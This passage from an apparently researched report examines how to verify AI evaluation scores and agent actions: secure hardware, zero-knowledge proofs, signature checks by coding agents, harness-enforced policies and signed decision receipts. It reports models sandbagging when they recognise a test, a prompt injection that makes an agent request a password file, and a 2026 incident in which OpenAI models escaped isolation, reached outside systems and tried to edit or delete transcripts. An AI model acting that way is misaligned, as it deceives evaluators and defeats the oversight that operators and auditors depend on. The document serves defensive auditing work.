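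Their prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The enclaves had no GPU and little memory, so the researchers compressed each weight to 4 bits.

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
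| GPU, 16-bit model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

A token is a word or part of one. The paper's headline figure is that an audit costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a GPU. This matches the cost of an audit on an ordinary processor. At the prices in the table, an audit in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU run.

A customer can also get a genuine score for a noticeably different model from the one they use, because the design lets a provider audit a compressed model and deploy the full one. A hardware report shows that the compressed model came from the full one, but the two versions scored 7.5 points apart here. The researchers attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text each setup could handle.

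Secure GPUs have since removed most of the computing overhead. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that language models ran 4% to 8% slower in the secure mode of NVIDIA's H100 chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still listed the lack of support for several linked GPUs as a limit on model size, but the secure mode now also encrypts the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

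### A closed Google model and a secret test

Trask and colleagues used an H100 to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model, on questions from a reserve set of the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had processed before. Google didn't have to reveal the weights, and AVERI, a non-profit auditing institute, didn't have to reveal the questions. A 2024 pilot had tested GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, on five questions.

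Each side also has to be sure that the other's program won't leak its secrets. The design lets a company hide parts of its code if software can confirm that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere. Google couldn't rewrite all its software this way for the pilot, so AVERI accepted some code that it couldn't inspect. Outsiders also can't rebuild the operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services sign and verify the hardware report.

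Trask and colleagues argue that cheating would require the cloud company and the chip maker to work together. That is less reassuring here because Google was the cloud company and also owned the model, and because physical attacks have already defeated this type of hardware. The paper reports no score. AVERI's staff judged the answers, so any score would depend on their judgement as well as on the hardware.

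### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, such as a model's weights. Readers don't have to trust a chip maker. The prover turns the calculation into equations between polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random points. In the simplest case, two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points. If the verifier chooses from N possible points, the chance that a false equation passes is at most d/N, which is negligible when N is around 2^124.

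South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used such proofs for test scores. (A zkSNARK is a zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.)

1. The provider converts the model into equations and creates two keys, a large one for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
2. It runs the model on the test in the ordinary way and records each input x and output y.
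3. For each pair, it proves that y is the model's output for x. The proof reveals a hash of the weights but not the weights.
4. It publishes all the proofs together. Readers check them, confirm that the hash is the same in each, and count the correct answers.

Publishing the proofs this way reveals every answer, which a competitor could use to train a copy of the model. The provider can add another proof that reveals only the final score, but must write new code for each type of test.

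The largest language model in the experiments was a 250,000-parameter version of nanoGPT. A proof for one token took 2,781 seconds to generate and required a 219 GB proving key, though a reader could check it in 2.69 seconds. At that rate, proving the answers to a test with 500 one-token answers would take one machine 16 days.

Those results are now out of date. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, another system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* presented a competing system and compared it with FlashProve.

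| System | Model and parameters | Measured proving time |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues (2024) | nanoGPT, 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion | 388.3 seconds for one run |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

FlashProve's time is an average over a batch of 24. By default, each proof covers the model's reading of 1,024 tokens but checks only the next token. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters per token. Even so, the model is more than a million times larger than the one South and colleagues could handle. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve keeps the weights secret and that Anthropic has released FlashProve's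 code.

Proving is still much slower than running the model. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve's proving time is 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to read the same text. Proving with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. These delays are a serious burden for a service that answers millions of people, but a test only has to be proved once. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, proving 500 such requests would cost $32 and take one GPU about 13 hours. Sable's proofs reveal something about the weights, so Solberg recommends Sable for open models.

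### Proofs about a stand-in

FlashProve and Sable prove the calculation of a modified model that uses whole numbers, not the floating-point model that customers normally pay for. They replace the model because a proof needs one exact answer, and tiny rounding differences in floating-point numbers can change the result when the same model runs on different software or in a different batch.

Song objects that this stand-in is not what the provider runs. Solberg's measurements suggest that the objection matters less for test scores than for individual replies. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. But the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A proved score could therefore be a good guide to the original model's score,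 provided the card states which version it describes.

Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, leaves the ordinary model in place and checks random samples of its calculation, allowing for rounding. So far Song has demonstrated it mainly on small models, including one with 0.6 billion parameters. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. The check may be enough to catch a provider that secretly switches to a cheaper model, but it could miss changes that alter a test score, because a score can depend on one token in each answer. Song estimates that lowering the threshold for replaced tokens from a half to a tenth would make each proof take 6.6 times the resources.

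### Llama 4 and the version that was not released

In April 2025, Meta promoted Llama 4 Maverick with a high score on LMArena, a site that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. The score came from an experimental chat version, not the model Meta released. If Meta had signed that score, the signature would still have been valid.

Hardware reports and zero-knowledge proofs would help when the released model differs from the one tested, because they tie a score to a hash of the tested weights. Anyone who downloaded the released model could hash its weights and find that the two hashes didn't match. The reports and proofs couldn't verify a ranking based on people's votes, but they could show which model had written the answers.

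Customers of a closed model can't do this, so they need evidence about the replies they get. Schnabl and colleagues provide it with every reply. South and colleagues suggest an approach that takes less computation, in which customers challenge the provider to prove a few replies afterwards. If a provider uses a different model for a fraction q of its replies, k random challenges will expose it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 10%, 30 challenges give a 96% chance. Replies that nobody challenges remain unverified.

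### The best of 27 variants

A publisher can mislead readers with genuine scores. Trask and colleagues cite a finding by Singh and others that one frontier laboratory tested 27 private model variants on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, and published the top scorer.

Suppose 27 variants are equally good, and each has an even chance of answering any of 500 questions correctly. The standard deviation of each variant's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The best of the 27 will score about 54.5% on average, although its true accuracy is 50%. The publisher can obtain a valid proof of that score, because the variant did answer those questions correctly. A certifier who sees only the winning variant will sign the score in good faith.

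The usual answer is for the publisher to commit to a test plan before the first run. It would publish a hash of a document that names the model, the test, the number of runs and the scoring method. Readers could later compare the results with the plan and notice a missing run or a more flattering formula. Schnabl and colleagues' design includes part of this. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test beforehand, and the signed result contains the test's hash, so the provider can't drop the hardest questions afterwards. Completed audits also go into a public log, where readers can count them.

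Such a commitment reduces selective reporting but does not end it. As with any hash commitment, the publisher can commit to several plans and reveal only one, so readers need to see how many it made. The publisher can also test all 27 variants in private and then write a plan for the winner. An auditor who keeps the questions secret, as AVERI did, makes that much harder, though the provider can still practise on similar questions. Plans also change for honest reasons, such as a fault in the test program, and readers then have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

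### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Following an evaluation plan exactly doesn't help if the test is bad. South and colleagues concede that a proved evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Duddu and colleagues similarly note that a hardware report can show that a provider ran a training program meant to protect people's privacy, but not that the program was free of bugs. Nor would such a report reveal that a scoring program marks wrong answers as right.

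Benchmark questions often leak into training data. Trask and colleagues cite a study by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. A model that has seen the questions in training can score well by remembering the answers, and a proof will correctly show that it gave those answers. Secure hardware can keep unused questions secret, which is why the Gemini pilot drew on AILuminate's reserve, but it can't undo an earlier leak. Laminator can attest which dataset a model trained on, but it records only the dataset's hash, which doesn't show whether the dataset contained the test questions.

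Schnabl and colleagues mention that a model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, for example by underperforming on purpose. Comparing hashes can't reveal this, because the same weights produce both kinds of behaviour. A proof covers only the model's answers to the test questions. If the model refuses a dangerous request in the test but helps a customer with a similar one, the customer has a false picture of the model even though the score is accurate and the proof is valid.

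The provider can cause a similar gap even if the model does not behave this way. A test may run the weights with no system prompt, while the product adds a long one, as Grok's did. A score tied only to the weights would stay attached to the product even after a prompt change made the model much less safe.

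## Whether the agent checks the file and obeys it

A signed, logged and accurate policy file protects a customer only if some program checks it and acts on the result. Ryan's tests showed that many package managers skip such checks by default. An AI agent could in principle make up for this, because it can read a project's files, notice a signature and run the command that verifies it.

### Opening, verifying and acting

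Suppose an agent finds a blocklist with a signature file beside it. Reading the signature file doesn't show whether it matches the blocklist, because its contents look like random characters. To verify the signature, the agent has to run the verification calculation with the right public key and compare the signer with the expected name. It then has to act on the result by refusing the blocklist if the check fails.

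An agent can read a signature without checking it, or continue after a check fails. It can also warn the user about a package only after installing it.

### 1,920 requests to install software

In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) gave coding agents copies of real research software and asked them to install it. Shan deposited the full plan, including the main hypothesis and the scoring rules, eight days before the first trial.

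Shan randomly chose six projects, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing, from the eligible ones on a list of 87, and made nine copies of each. One copy was unmodified. Four copies each had one kind of evidence about the software's origin, which Shan calls a trust signal: a signed release, signed build provenance, a list of the software's components, or a statement of the project's official channels. In two more, the signature or provenance came from an identity that the project's files did not name, as in a forged release. One copy had all four signals, and one had contradictions in the project's metadata.

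The trials used three models: Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model running on an ordinary computer; Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap hosted model; and Claude Sonnet 5, a common default in coding tools. Each model ran in two harnesses, one of which prompted for approval before every command. Shan scored the trials from records of which files the agent opened and which commands it ran, not from the agent's own reports.

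| Copy of the project | Trials | Opened a signal before deciding | Opened one at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 384 | 0 | 0 |
| List of components | 192 | 1 | 3 |
| Signed release | 192 | 0 | 2 |
| Release signed by the wrong identity | 192 | 1 | 1 |
| Signed build provenance | 192 | 4 | 4 |
| Provenance from the wrong identity | 192 | 0 | 0 |
| Statement of official channels | 192 | 2 | 2 |
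| All four signals | 192 | 0 | 1 |
| Contradictory metadata | 192 | 1 | 2 |

The agent opened a signal before deciding whether to install in only 9 of the 1,920 trials (0.5%). All nine involved Claude Sonnet 5, and in three the agent ran out of turns or produced unreadable output without installing anything. The registered test compared copies with added signals (8 of 1,344 trials) with unmodified copies (0 of 384) and found no measurable difference (p = 0.50). The unmodified copies had no added signals to open, so this comparison is less informative than how rarely agents opened the signals that were present.

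No agent ran a verification command in any of the 2,114 completed trials, which include a smaller set with more capable models. Shan labels a trial "verified then proceeded" if the agent opened a signal and then installed the software, even though it ran no such command. Forged evidence made no visible difference because agents never ran the check that would have exposed it. They fetched the release signature or its key in 2 of 192 trials when the signature was valid and in 1 of 192 when it came from the wrong identity.

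The extra trials tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6 on only the unmodified copies and those with all four signals. Kimi opened a signal in one of 72 trials, GPT-5.6 in none of 72, and Fable in none of 50 before the study reached its $100 spending limit. Fable cost about $1 a trial, ten times as much as Sonnet, but did not check more often. With only 50 trials, though, Fable's true rate of opening a signal could be as high as 7%.

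### How far the result reaches

The agents had no network connection, so they couldn't check a public transparency log. Most of their installation commands failed because the software depended on other packages they couldn't download. They may also have lacked a program for checking signatures, since Shan had preinstalled only basic build tools. An agent with better tools might have done more.

Seven of the eight agents that opened an added signal before deciding were working on the same project, faasm. Faasm lacks the usual Python packaging files, which may have led the agents to look around more. A script granted every approval request, so the trials show what happens when an agent has to ask, but not when a person refuses.

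Each harness used one fixed prompt, a request for an installation. The results are therefore good evidence that these agents don't verify signatures on their own initiative, but they don't show what the agents would do if told to. No trial involved a policy file or a blocklist, which an agent might treat with more care than a list of components.

### Agents that notice a problem too late

An earlier study, *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026), tested whether agents notice tampering with a project's setup instructions. It ran twelve scenarios on nine combinations of harness and model. The attacks relied on the assumption that a project's documents point to packages its developer would want.

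Nearly every agent caught obviously misspelled package names, but most installed packages from untrusted sources. In 270 runs, none refused to install a version with a published vulnerability. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, named the vulnerability in 28 of its 30 runs, but only after installing the package. Bagmar and Saraf count this as a failure because the insecure version is already in place, although a developer may still have time to replace it.

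The harness strongly affected how often models caught the attack. Opus 4.8 caught one untrusted source in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. Bagmar and Saraf attribute this to Claude Code's pause before each command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught a variant of the attack with an external web address in none of 10 runs in Claude Code but in all 10 in Copilot CLI, which they attribute to Copilot's security-focused system prompt.

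Shan's trials suggest that a pause by itself doesn't lead agents to look for signatures. Agents that had to ask for approval opened a signal in 3 of 960 trials, compared with 6 of 960 for agents that didn't have to ask. A pause may still help agents notice a suspicious address, which is a different task from checking a signature.

### Moving the check into the harness

Shan concludes that verification has to be built into the harness, and would recommend none of the models to a researcher looking to license one for verified installations. A buyer should ask instead whether the harness checks signatures before an installation runs and logs the result. The trials show that something is missing, but not how well such a harness would work, because Shan did not test one. The main argument for using one is that a harness, unlike a model, runs the same check every time.

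Bagmar and Saraf built a small example for Claude Code in about 400 lines of Python. It examines each `pip install` command before it runs and blocks packages with suspicious names, untrusted sources or known vulnerabilities. It caught 10 of the 11 scenarios they tried. In the one it missed, an error message recommended a real but unrelated package, which every model had refused to install. Its name and source checks also raised false alarms on 5 of the 1,000 most popular Python packages.

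They tested the program on the attacks they had designed it to catch, so its success rate against new ones is unknown. It also inspects only one kind of command, and an agent can install packages in other ways. It doesn't check signatures, so it shows where a check can go but doesn't perform the one that Shan found missing.

### Microsoft's design for signed policies

Microsoft has designed a way for the harness to check policy files. Its Agent Governance Toolkit is open-source software that applies a company's rules to what agents do. In the proposal on policy distribution mentioned earlier, Microsoft concedes that the toolkit loads any policy file on disk that is in a valid format, without checking its hash or who published it. Anyone who can write to the right folder can therefore change the rules for every agent that uses them.

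The proposal, dated May 29, 2026, would add several protections:

- The publisher puts its policies in a bundle with a list of every file's hash, and signs the list. The toolkit refuses a bundle with missing or unlisted files.
- The customer keeps a trust file that names the publishers it accepts, their keys, and the kinds of rules each may change. The trust file starts empty, so no bundle loads until the customer adds a publisher.
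- A lockfile records the exact hash of each bundle the customer has installed.
- By default, each bundle must also appear in a transparency log. Nobody may publish a second file under an existing version number, so there could not be two different version 42s.

If any check fails, the bundle does not load, and there is no option to "warn and continue". This is stricter than Red Hat's treatment of unsigned agent cards.

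Without the limits in the trust file, a publisher with a valid signature could change anything. With them, a customer could let an outside specialist add content filters but not alter the rules on network access. The toolkit would work out what a bundle changes by reading its rules, since the publisher's description might be wrong. Prohibitions would accumulate, so if the company's bundle forbids a domain, no other bundle can allow it. But a publisher could presumably still drop a domain from the next version of its own blocklist, and the customer would have to notice this before accepting the new hash.

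The trust file is the weak point, because an attacker who can edit it can add a publisher. Microsoft leaves its protection to the customer's existing controls, such as file permissions, and has the toolkit record the file's hash at every start so that someone can spot a change. Microsoft expects the empty default to frustrate new users, but would rather give them a clear error message and a one-line command for adding a publisher than trust any publisher in advance.

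### Authenticated Workflows: a signature on every action

Even a policy that loads correctly can fail to govern an action if an agent reaches a tool without passing through the check. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, describe a system that signs each request an agent makes, such as reading a file or sending an email, together with the policy that applies to it:

signature = Sign(K, arguments || policy)

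Here K is the caller's key and || joins the two parts. A checker at the receiving end does the following before the action runs:

1. It verifies the signature, so nobody can alter the request or send it in another agent's name.
2. It confirms that nobody has substituted a different policy.
3. It combines the caller's policy with the tool's own and tests the request against both.

The agent can take an action only if both policies allow it and neither forbids it. If the company allows tools A, B and C, the tool owner allows B, C and D, and the company's security team forbids C, the agent can use only B. A policy can also require a signed statement that an earlier step has finished, such as the removal of personal details from a file by a program before the agent exports it.

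Rajagopalan and Rao connected the system to nine agent frameworks and ran 174 tests. The system blocked every attack without blocking any legitimate action. The checks added less than a millisecond to a local action, though an optional review by a language model added 150 to 500 milliseconds. The tests repeat only 18 attack variants across different frameworks and settings. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, the company behind the system, so independent tests would be more convincing.

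The paper overstates the protection when it says that an attacker would have to break the cryptography. In its own example, instructions hidden in a document cause an agent to request a file of passwords. The request has a valid signature because it does come from that agent. It fails only because the policy forbids access to such files, so a carelessly written policy would let it through. The design also assumes that nobody can bypass the checkers and that the central services holding the keys and policies can be trusted. If a provider runs those services, the customer still has to trust the provider.

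### What exists today

Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* labels a decision "accepted" if it has been implemented and "proposed" if it is under review. The policy distribution design is "proposed", and Microsoft lists writing the software for it as follow-up work. The decision to block an action when a policy check produces an error is "accepted".

Microsoft has also published *agt-policies*, a software package that copies some policy bundles out of the agent's working folder so the agent can't overwrite the rules between loading and use. This closes the kind of gap behind the APT flaw. At the toolkit's launch in April, Microsoft (2026) listed signing and verification among its features for plugins, which are add-ons for agents, so plugins were signed before the policies that govern the agents were.

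| Check | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bagmar and Saraf's check before installation | Open-source prototype | Caught 10 of 11 scenarios it was built for |
| Microsoft's blocking of forbidden actions | Released | Accepted design and working integrations |
| Microsoft's signed policy bundles, trust file and lockfile | Proposed | No tests of a finished system |
| A signature on Microsoft's trust file | Possible later addition | None |
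| Authenticated Workflows | Working system, according to its designers | The designers' own 174 tests |

### Rules as text and rules as code

Once a harness has correctly verified a policy file and pasted it into the model's instructions, the policy is ordinary text and the signature has no further effect. Rajagopalan and Rao point out that a model processes instructions and documents in the same way, so a sentence on a web page that contradicts the policy can also influence what the model does.

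A model can also follow a written rule too narrowly, applying it only to the danger it mentions. When Bagmar and Saraf told agents to be careful about where packages came from, detection of one hidden source rose from 0% to 93%. The same instructions had no effect on packages with known vulnerabilities, even when an agent remarked that a version was "quite old". A separate instruction to check versions raised refusals of one such package from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10.

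The same problem affects a check whose result reaches the model only as text. npm prints a security warning after it installs a vulnerable package. In 20 such installations, Opus 4.8 passed the warning on to the user every time, while GPT-5.5 did so once. A harness that verified a blocklist and only told the model that the check had failed would likewise depend on the model to act on that message.

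Code can enforce a rule even if the model ignores it. For example, the harness checks the address of each domain the agent requests against the blocklist and refuses to connect if the domain is listed. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes how Microsoft's toolkit enforces rules in code for agents built with the Strands framework. The rules can allow an action, deny it, or "steer" the agent by returning advice. Code alone determines whether an action is allowed or denied, but steering works only if the model follows the advice.

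The maxrave.dev blog post *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure* repeats a claim from the toolkit's own documentation that agents broke 26.67% of rules given in a prompt and none enforced by the toolkit. The difference is striking, but the evidence for it is weak. The 26.67% could come from as few as 4 violations in 15 tests. The zero is close to guaranteed for any action the toolkit can recognise and block, and is little evidence about other actions.

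The main weakness of rules in code is that they can miss other actions with the same effect. A harness that blocks one download command may still allow a script that fetches the same file. *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party guide, notes that the toolkit works inside the Python program that runs the agent, not in the operating system, and that the project recommends running agents in separate containers for stronger isolation. If a container has no access to a domain, developers don't need to anticipate every command that might reach it.

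Some rules are also hard to write as code. Code can check "never contact this domain", but "do not reveal anything confidential" needs judgement about each sentence. A company's policy will often contain both kinds. Microsoft complains that rules are now scattered across system prompts, application code, content classifiers and policy engines. Its Agent Control Specification is a proposed format for a single portable file that describes how a harness should enforce them. Without something like this, an auditor who verifies a policy file still has to find out which rules the harness enforces and which the model is only asked to follow.

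### What people make of a signed statement

When a harness requires a person's approval, that person has to understand the evidence. PyPI, Python's package registry, began accepting signed statements about packages in 2024, but PyPI (2026) acknowledges that it launched them without a display the average user could easily understand. OpenSSF then paid for interviews with maintainers, security researchers and people who install packages. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports that people can't tell from a status mark alone what it demonstrates, that terms such as "provenance" need explaining, and that most users care more about whether a package is useful than whether it is secure.

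The first results went live on PyPI in November 2026, with redesigned project pages and a separate security tab. PyPI's plan for the tab includes clear notices when provenance is missing or has changed. PyPI also planned to label the details it had verified itself, so that readers could give them more weight. OpenSSF found that most people would never scroll far enough to see this information if it were lower on a page, a problem the separate tab addresses.

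Clearer wording can also make people too confident. OpenSSF's *Style guide* reports tests of statements with words such as "approve", "verify" and "confirm". Users generally understood the statements and said they made a package seem safer and more "official", especially if it had few downloads. The guide concedes that the wording may not be fully precise. The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance, so a notice about missing or changed provenance would not have warned anyone about them, and a reassuring label might have encouraged people to install them.

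## What an auditor can check afterwards: signed records of decisions

Suppose an agent visits a malicious domain in March, and an auditor investigates in September. The blocklist provider is at fault if version 42 of the list lacked that domain, while the operator (the company running the agent) is at fault if it had switched the check off. But an operator that can edit its own log can add a false entry showing that the harness consulted version 42 and did not find the domain. The auditor therefore needs to know which version of which policy governed the action, and whether the operator could have altered the record of it.

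A receipt is a signed record of one agent decision, including which policy was applied. The harness, or a program between the agent and its tools, creates the receipt at the time of the decision.

### One receipt, field by field

In *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) proposes a receipt format called Acta. Each receipt is a short, signed JSON object. In one example, an agent tries to delete a database and the policy forbids it.

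| Field | Example | Meaning | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `type` | protectmcp:decision | The kind of receipt | Yes |
| `tool_name` | delete_database | The tool the agent tried to use | Yes |
| `decision` | deny | Allow, deny, limit the rate or ask a person | Yes |
| `reason` | tier_insufficient | A code for why | No |
| `agent_tier`, `required_tier` | signed-known, privileged | The agent's level of trust, and the level the tool needs | No |
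| `policy_digest` | sha256:a8f3...c91e | A hash of the policy applied | No |
| `session_id` | ses_7f8a2b | The session | No |
| `issued_at` | 2026-03-22, 14:32:04 | The time, by the issuer's own clock | Yes |
| `issuer_id` | sb:issuer:4Kpm7Q3wXx2b | The key that signed the receipt | Yes |

The policy hash matters most to the auditor. The issuer computes it from a list of file names and hashes, as a publisher does for a whole folder, and the auditor can recompute it from the policy files. Joining the files into one text before hashing would be unsafe because different sets of files could then have the same hash. For example, "ab" followed by "c" gives the same text as "a" followed by "bc". Farley suggests publishing each policy at a web address that contains its hash, but an issuer can also share a confidential policy privately.

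The field that identifies the policy is optional, so a valid Acta receipt may omit it. Farley also forbids raw prompts and tool arguments in receipts, to protect privacy. A receipt can therefore show that the harness allowed a web request under version 42 without showing which domain the agent requested. Another optional field holds a hash of the tool's input, but an auditor can use it only if the operator has kept the input.

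An "allow" receipt is evidence only that a tool call was permitted. The tool may have failed or never run. Farley calls confusing permission with execution a common error in receipt formats, and records the outcome in a second receipt, issued after the tool returns.

### Drafts, not standards

Acta is not a standard but an individual Internet-Draft, a type of proposal that anyone can submit to the IETF. The August 2026 version expires on March 2, 2027. Farley lists eleven related pieces of software, but most come from ScopeBlind, Farley's organisation. Microsoft's governance toolkit can read the receipts but does not sign them.

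A rival draft, Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, uses the signature format of SCITT, the IETF's design for logging signed statements. An operator could register these receipts in a SCITT log directly, whereas Acta receipts need an adapter. The draft also requires a hash of the action's parameters, with an optional secret key to prevent anyone from guessing the parameters from the hash. But each receipt includes only the rule behind the decision, and the draft leaves the hash of the whole policy to a later document. Acta is therefore currently more useful to an auditor who wants to know which blocklist applied.

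### Chains and anchors

An operator holds its own signing key, so it can sign a new receipt for an old decision. To make this harder, each Acta receipt can include a hash of the previous receipt, including its signature. If somebody alters the third receipt, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth, and an outsider can't repair the chain without the key.

The operator can rewrite the third receipt, then the fourth and fifth, and sign them all again, and the new chain will pass every check. Deleting the fifth receipt is even easier because no later receipt refers to it. Farley points out that the latest receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide.

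A hash chain also protects only the fields included in each hash. *AIVS* (Stone, 2026), a draft that expired in September, leaves an action's inputs and outputs out of the hash, so a recorded web address could be changed without breaking the chain.

The usual remedy is anchoring, in which the operator regularly sends a hash of its records to a system it doesn't control. Brömme proposes a blockchain, a shared ledger that many parties maintain, but accepts that a transparency log or timestamp authority could also work. If the operator anchors its chain every hour, it can still change a record made at 14:10 until the 15:00 anchor fixes it. That anchor shows only that the record existed by 15:00. Acta makes anchoring optional, but *Compliance Receipts Profile* (Gomes Marques, 2026) requires at least one outside timestamp.

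Brömme's proposal responds to an incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolation and accessed other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They also found attempts to spoof, edit or delete transcripts, which is a strong reason to keep records where agents can't reach them.

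Anchoring would have protected only the records that the system captured and anchored before an agent tampered with them. Brömme, who has not tested the design, also concedes that a compromised logging program could anchor a harmless substitute for the real record. An operator could also keep two anchored chains and show each to a different auditor. Only a shared, witnessed log would expose this split view.

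### Proof of Execution and its seven assumptions

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, try to prove that a record which passes their checks describes what the agent really did. They divide the work among four components:

1. The planner, which contains the language model, proposes an action.
2. The gateway compares the action with a "contract" that sets out the agent's permissions, and signs a decision to allow or deny it.
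3. The effector, the only component with the power to act, carries out permitted actions.
4. The recorder signs each event and adds it to a hash chain.

A validator then checks that the contract was in force, that the gateway permitted every action, that denied actions had no recorded effect, that the chain is unbroken, and that the saved inputs match their hashes. The last check lets an auditor replay the run with the same inputs.

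Their theorem limits the chance that a misleading record passes:

P(misleading record passes) ≤ ε(cryptography) + ε(missing events) + ε(undeclared inputs) + ε(clock)

The first term is the chance of breaking the signatures or the hash function, which is negligible. The others depend on how well the operator runs the system. If the chance of a missing event is 1%, the limit can't fall below 1%, however strong the signatures are. The theorem also assumes that the gateway and recorder are honest.

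| Assumption | Whom the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a signature | The cryptographers who studied the scheme |
| Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | The cryptographers who studied the hash function |
| The gateway's key is safe, and it issues one decision per action | Whoever runs the gateway |
| The recorder's key is safe, and it numbers events in order | Whoever runs the recorder |
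| The recorder seals an entry before each lasting effect | Whoever controls passwords and access rights |
| Each step declares every input that affects it | The developers of the agent and its tools |
| The recorder's clock never runs backwards | Whoever runs the recorder |

One company may well be responsible for the last five rows. In that case, the theorem is useful against a hijacked model or an intruder who edits the log, but an auditor who suspects the operator has to assume that the operator is honest. With Omega, the research system that runs its policy checker in protected memory, the auditor has to trust the hardware instead.

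In a prototype on one machine, the method added only about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which was 66% of the time for the simplest task but 4% for a batch of 50. The validator rejected every forged or altered record in two kinds of attack, each tried 10,000 times. Rhodes and Kang say this confirms only that the mechanism works, since the attacks broke rules that the validator checks directly. They also note that if a contract permits harmful actions, the record of those actions will still be valid.

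### The fourth email

The most serious objection to all these records is that they may be incomplete. Zhao (2026) illustrates this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* with an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes every check, and lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have sent it from the same account.

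Zhao proves that no check of the agent's log alone can settle whether the agent sent only approved emails. In one possible history, the agent sent two approved emails. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both, so any check that reads only the log must give the same verdict. Either "true" or "false" would be wrong in one of the histories, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". Signatures and anchors don't help because they cover only the entries the operator submitted.

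Disproving the claim takes much less evidence. A single email in the mail gateway's log is enough if the record of approvals is complete and contains no approval for that email.

Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and others on logs that a harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over such a log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small, but the result fits Zhao's argument.

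A log can list every action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data it returned.

### No record, no action

One reply to the objection is to prevent unrecorded actions. Rhodes and Kang give only the effector the credentials to change anything, and require it to get a signed acknowledgement from the recorder before it acts. Every action within the system's boundary then has an entry, unless somebody leaks a credential.

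*Agent Authenticator* (2026) applies a similar rule to online services. A separate program must sign every call that needs a credential, and it records each call when it signs. Each call also carries the latest hash in the chain, which gives the service receiving it evidence that can reveal later changes to the record. An administrator can stop the program, but this leaves a visible gap. Actions such as editing a local file need no credential, so the program relies on the harness to report them and labels those entries as reported by the harness.

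In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) has the receiving service write the receipt, sign it with its own key, encrypt it for the agent's owner and publish it in a transparency log. The operator can't forge the receipt but could collude with the service, and the owner may not notice if a service issues no receipt. Figuera admits that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

For a few high-risk actions, the receiving system can refuse to act without evidence. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes an agent that can request a software release but cannot carry it out. The agent first gets a one-time identifier from a control program called a hub. It then collects signed statements from the testing system, the code review system and the security scanner, each containing that identifier and an expiry time. The hub checks that the statements satisfy the policy,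 which might require two approvals and no serious vulnerabilities, before it authorises the release and logs the decision. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) instead proposes requiring a mathematical proof that the action meets a formal policy.

This is the most convincing reply, because an agent that avoids the hub can't release anything. But it covers only designated actions, and a compromised scanner can sign a false statement. An agent could also split a harmful plan into steps that each pass.

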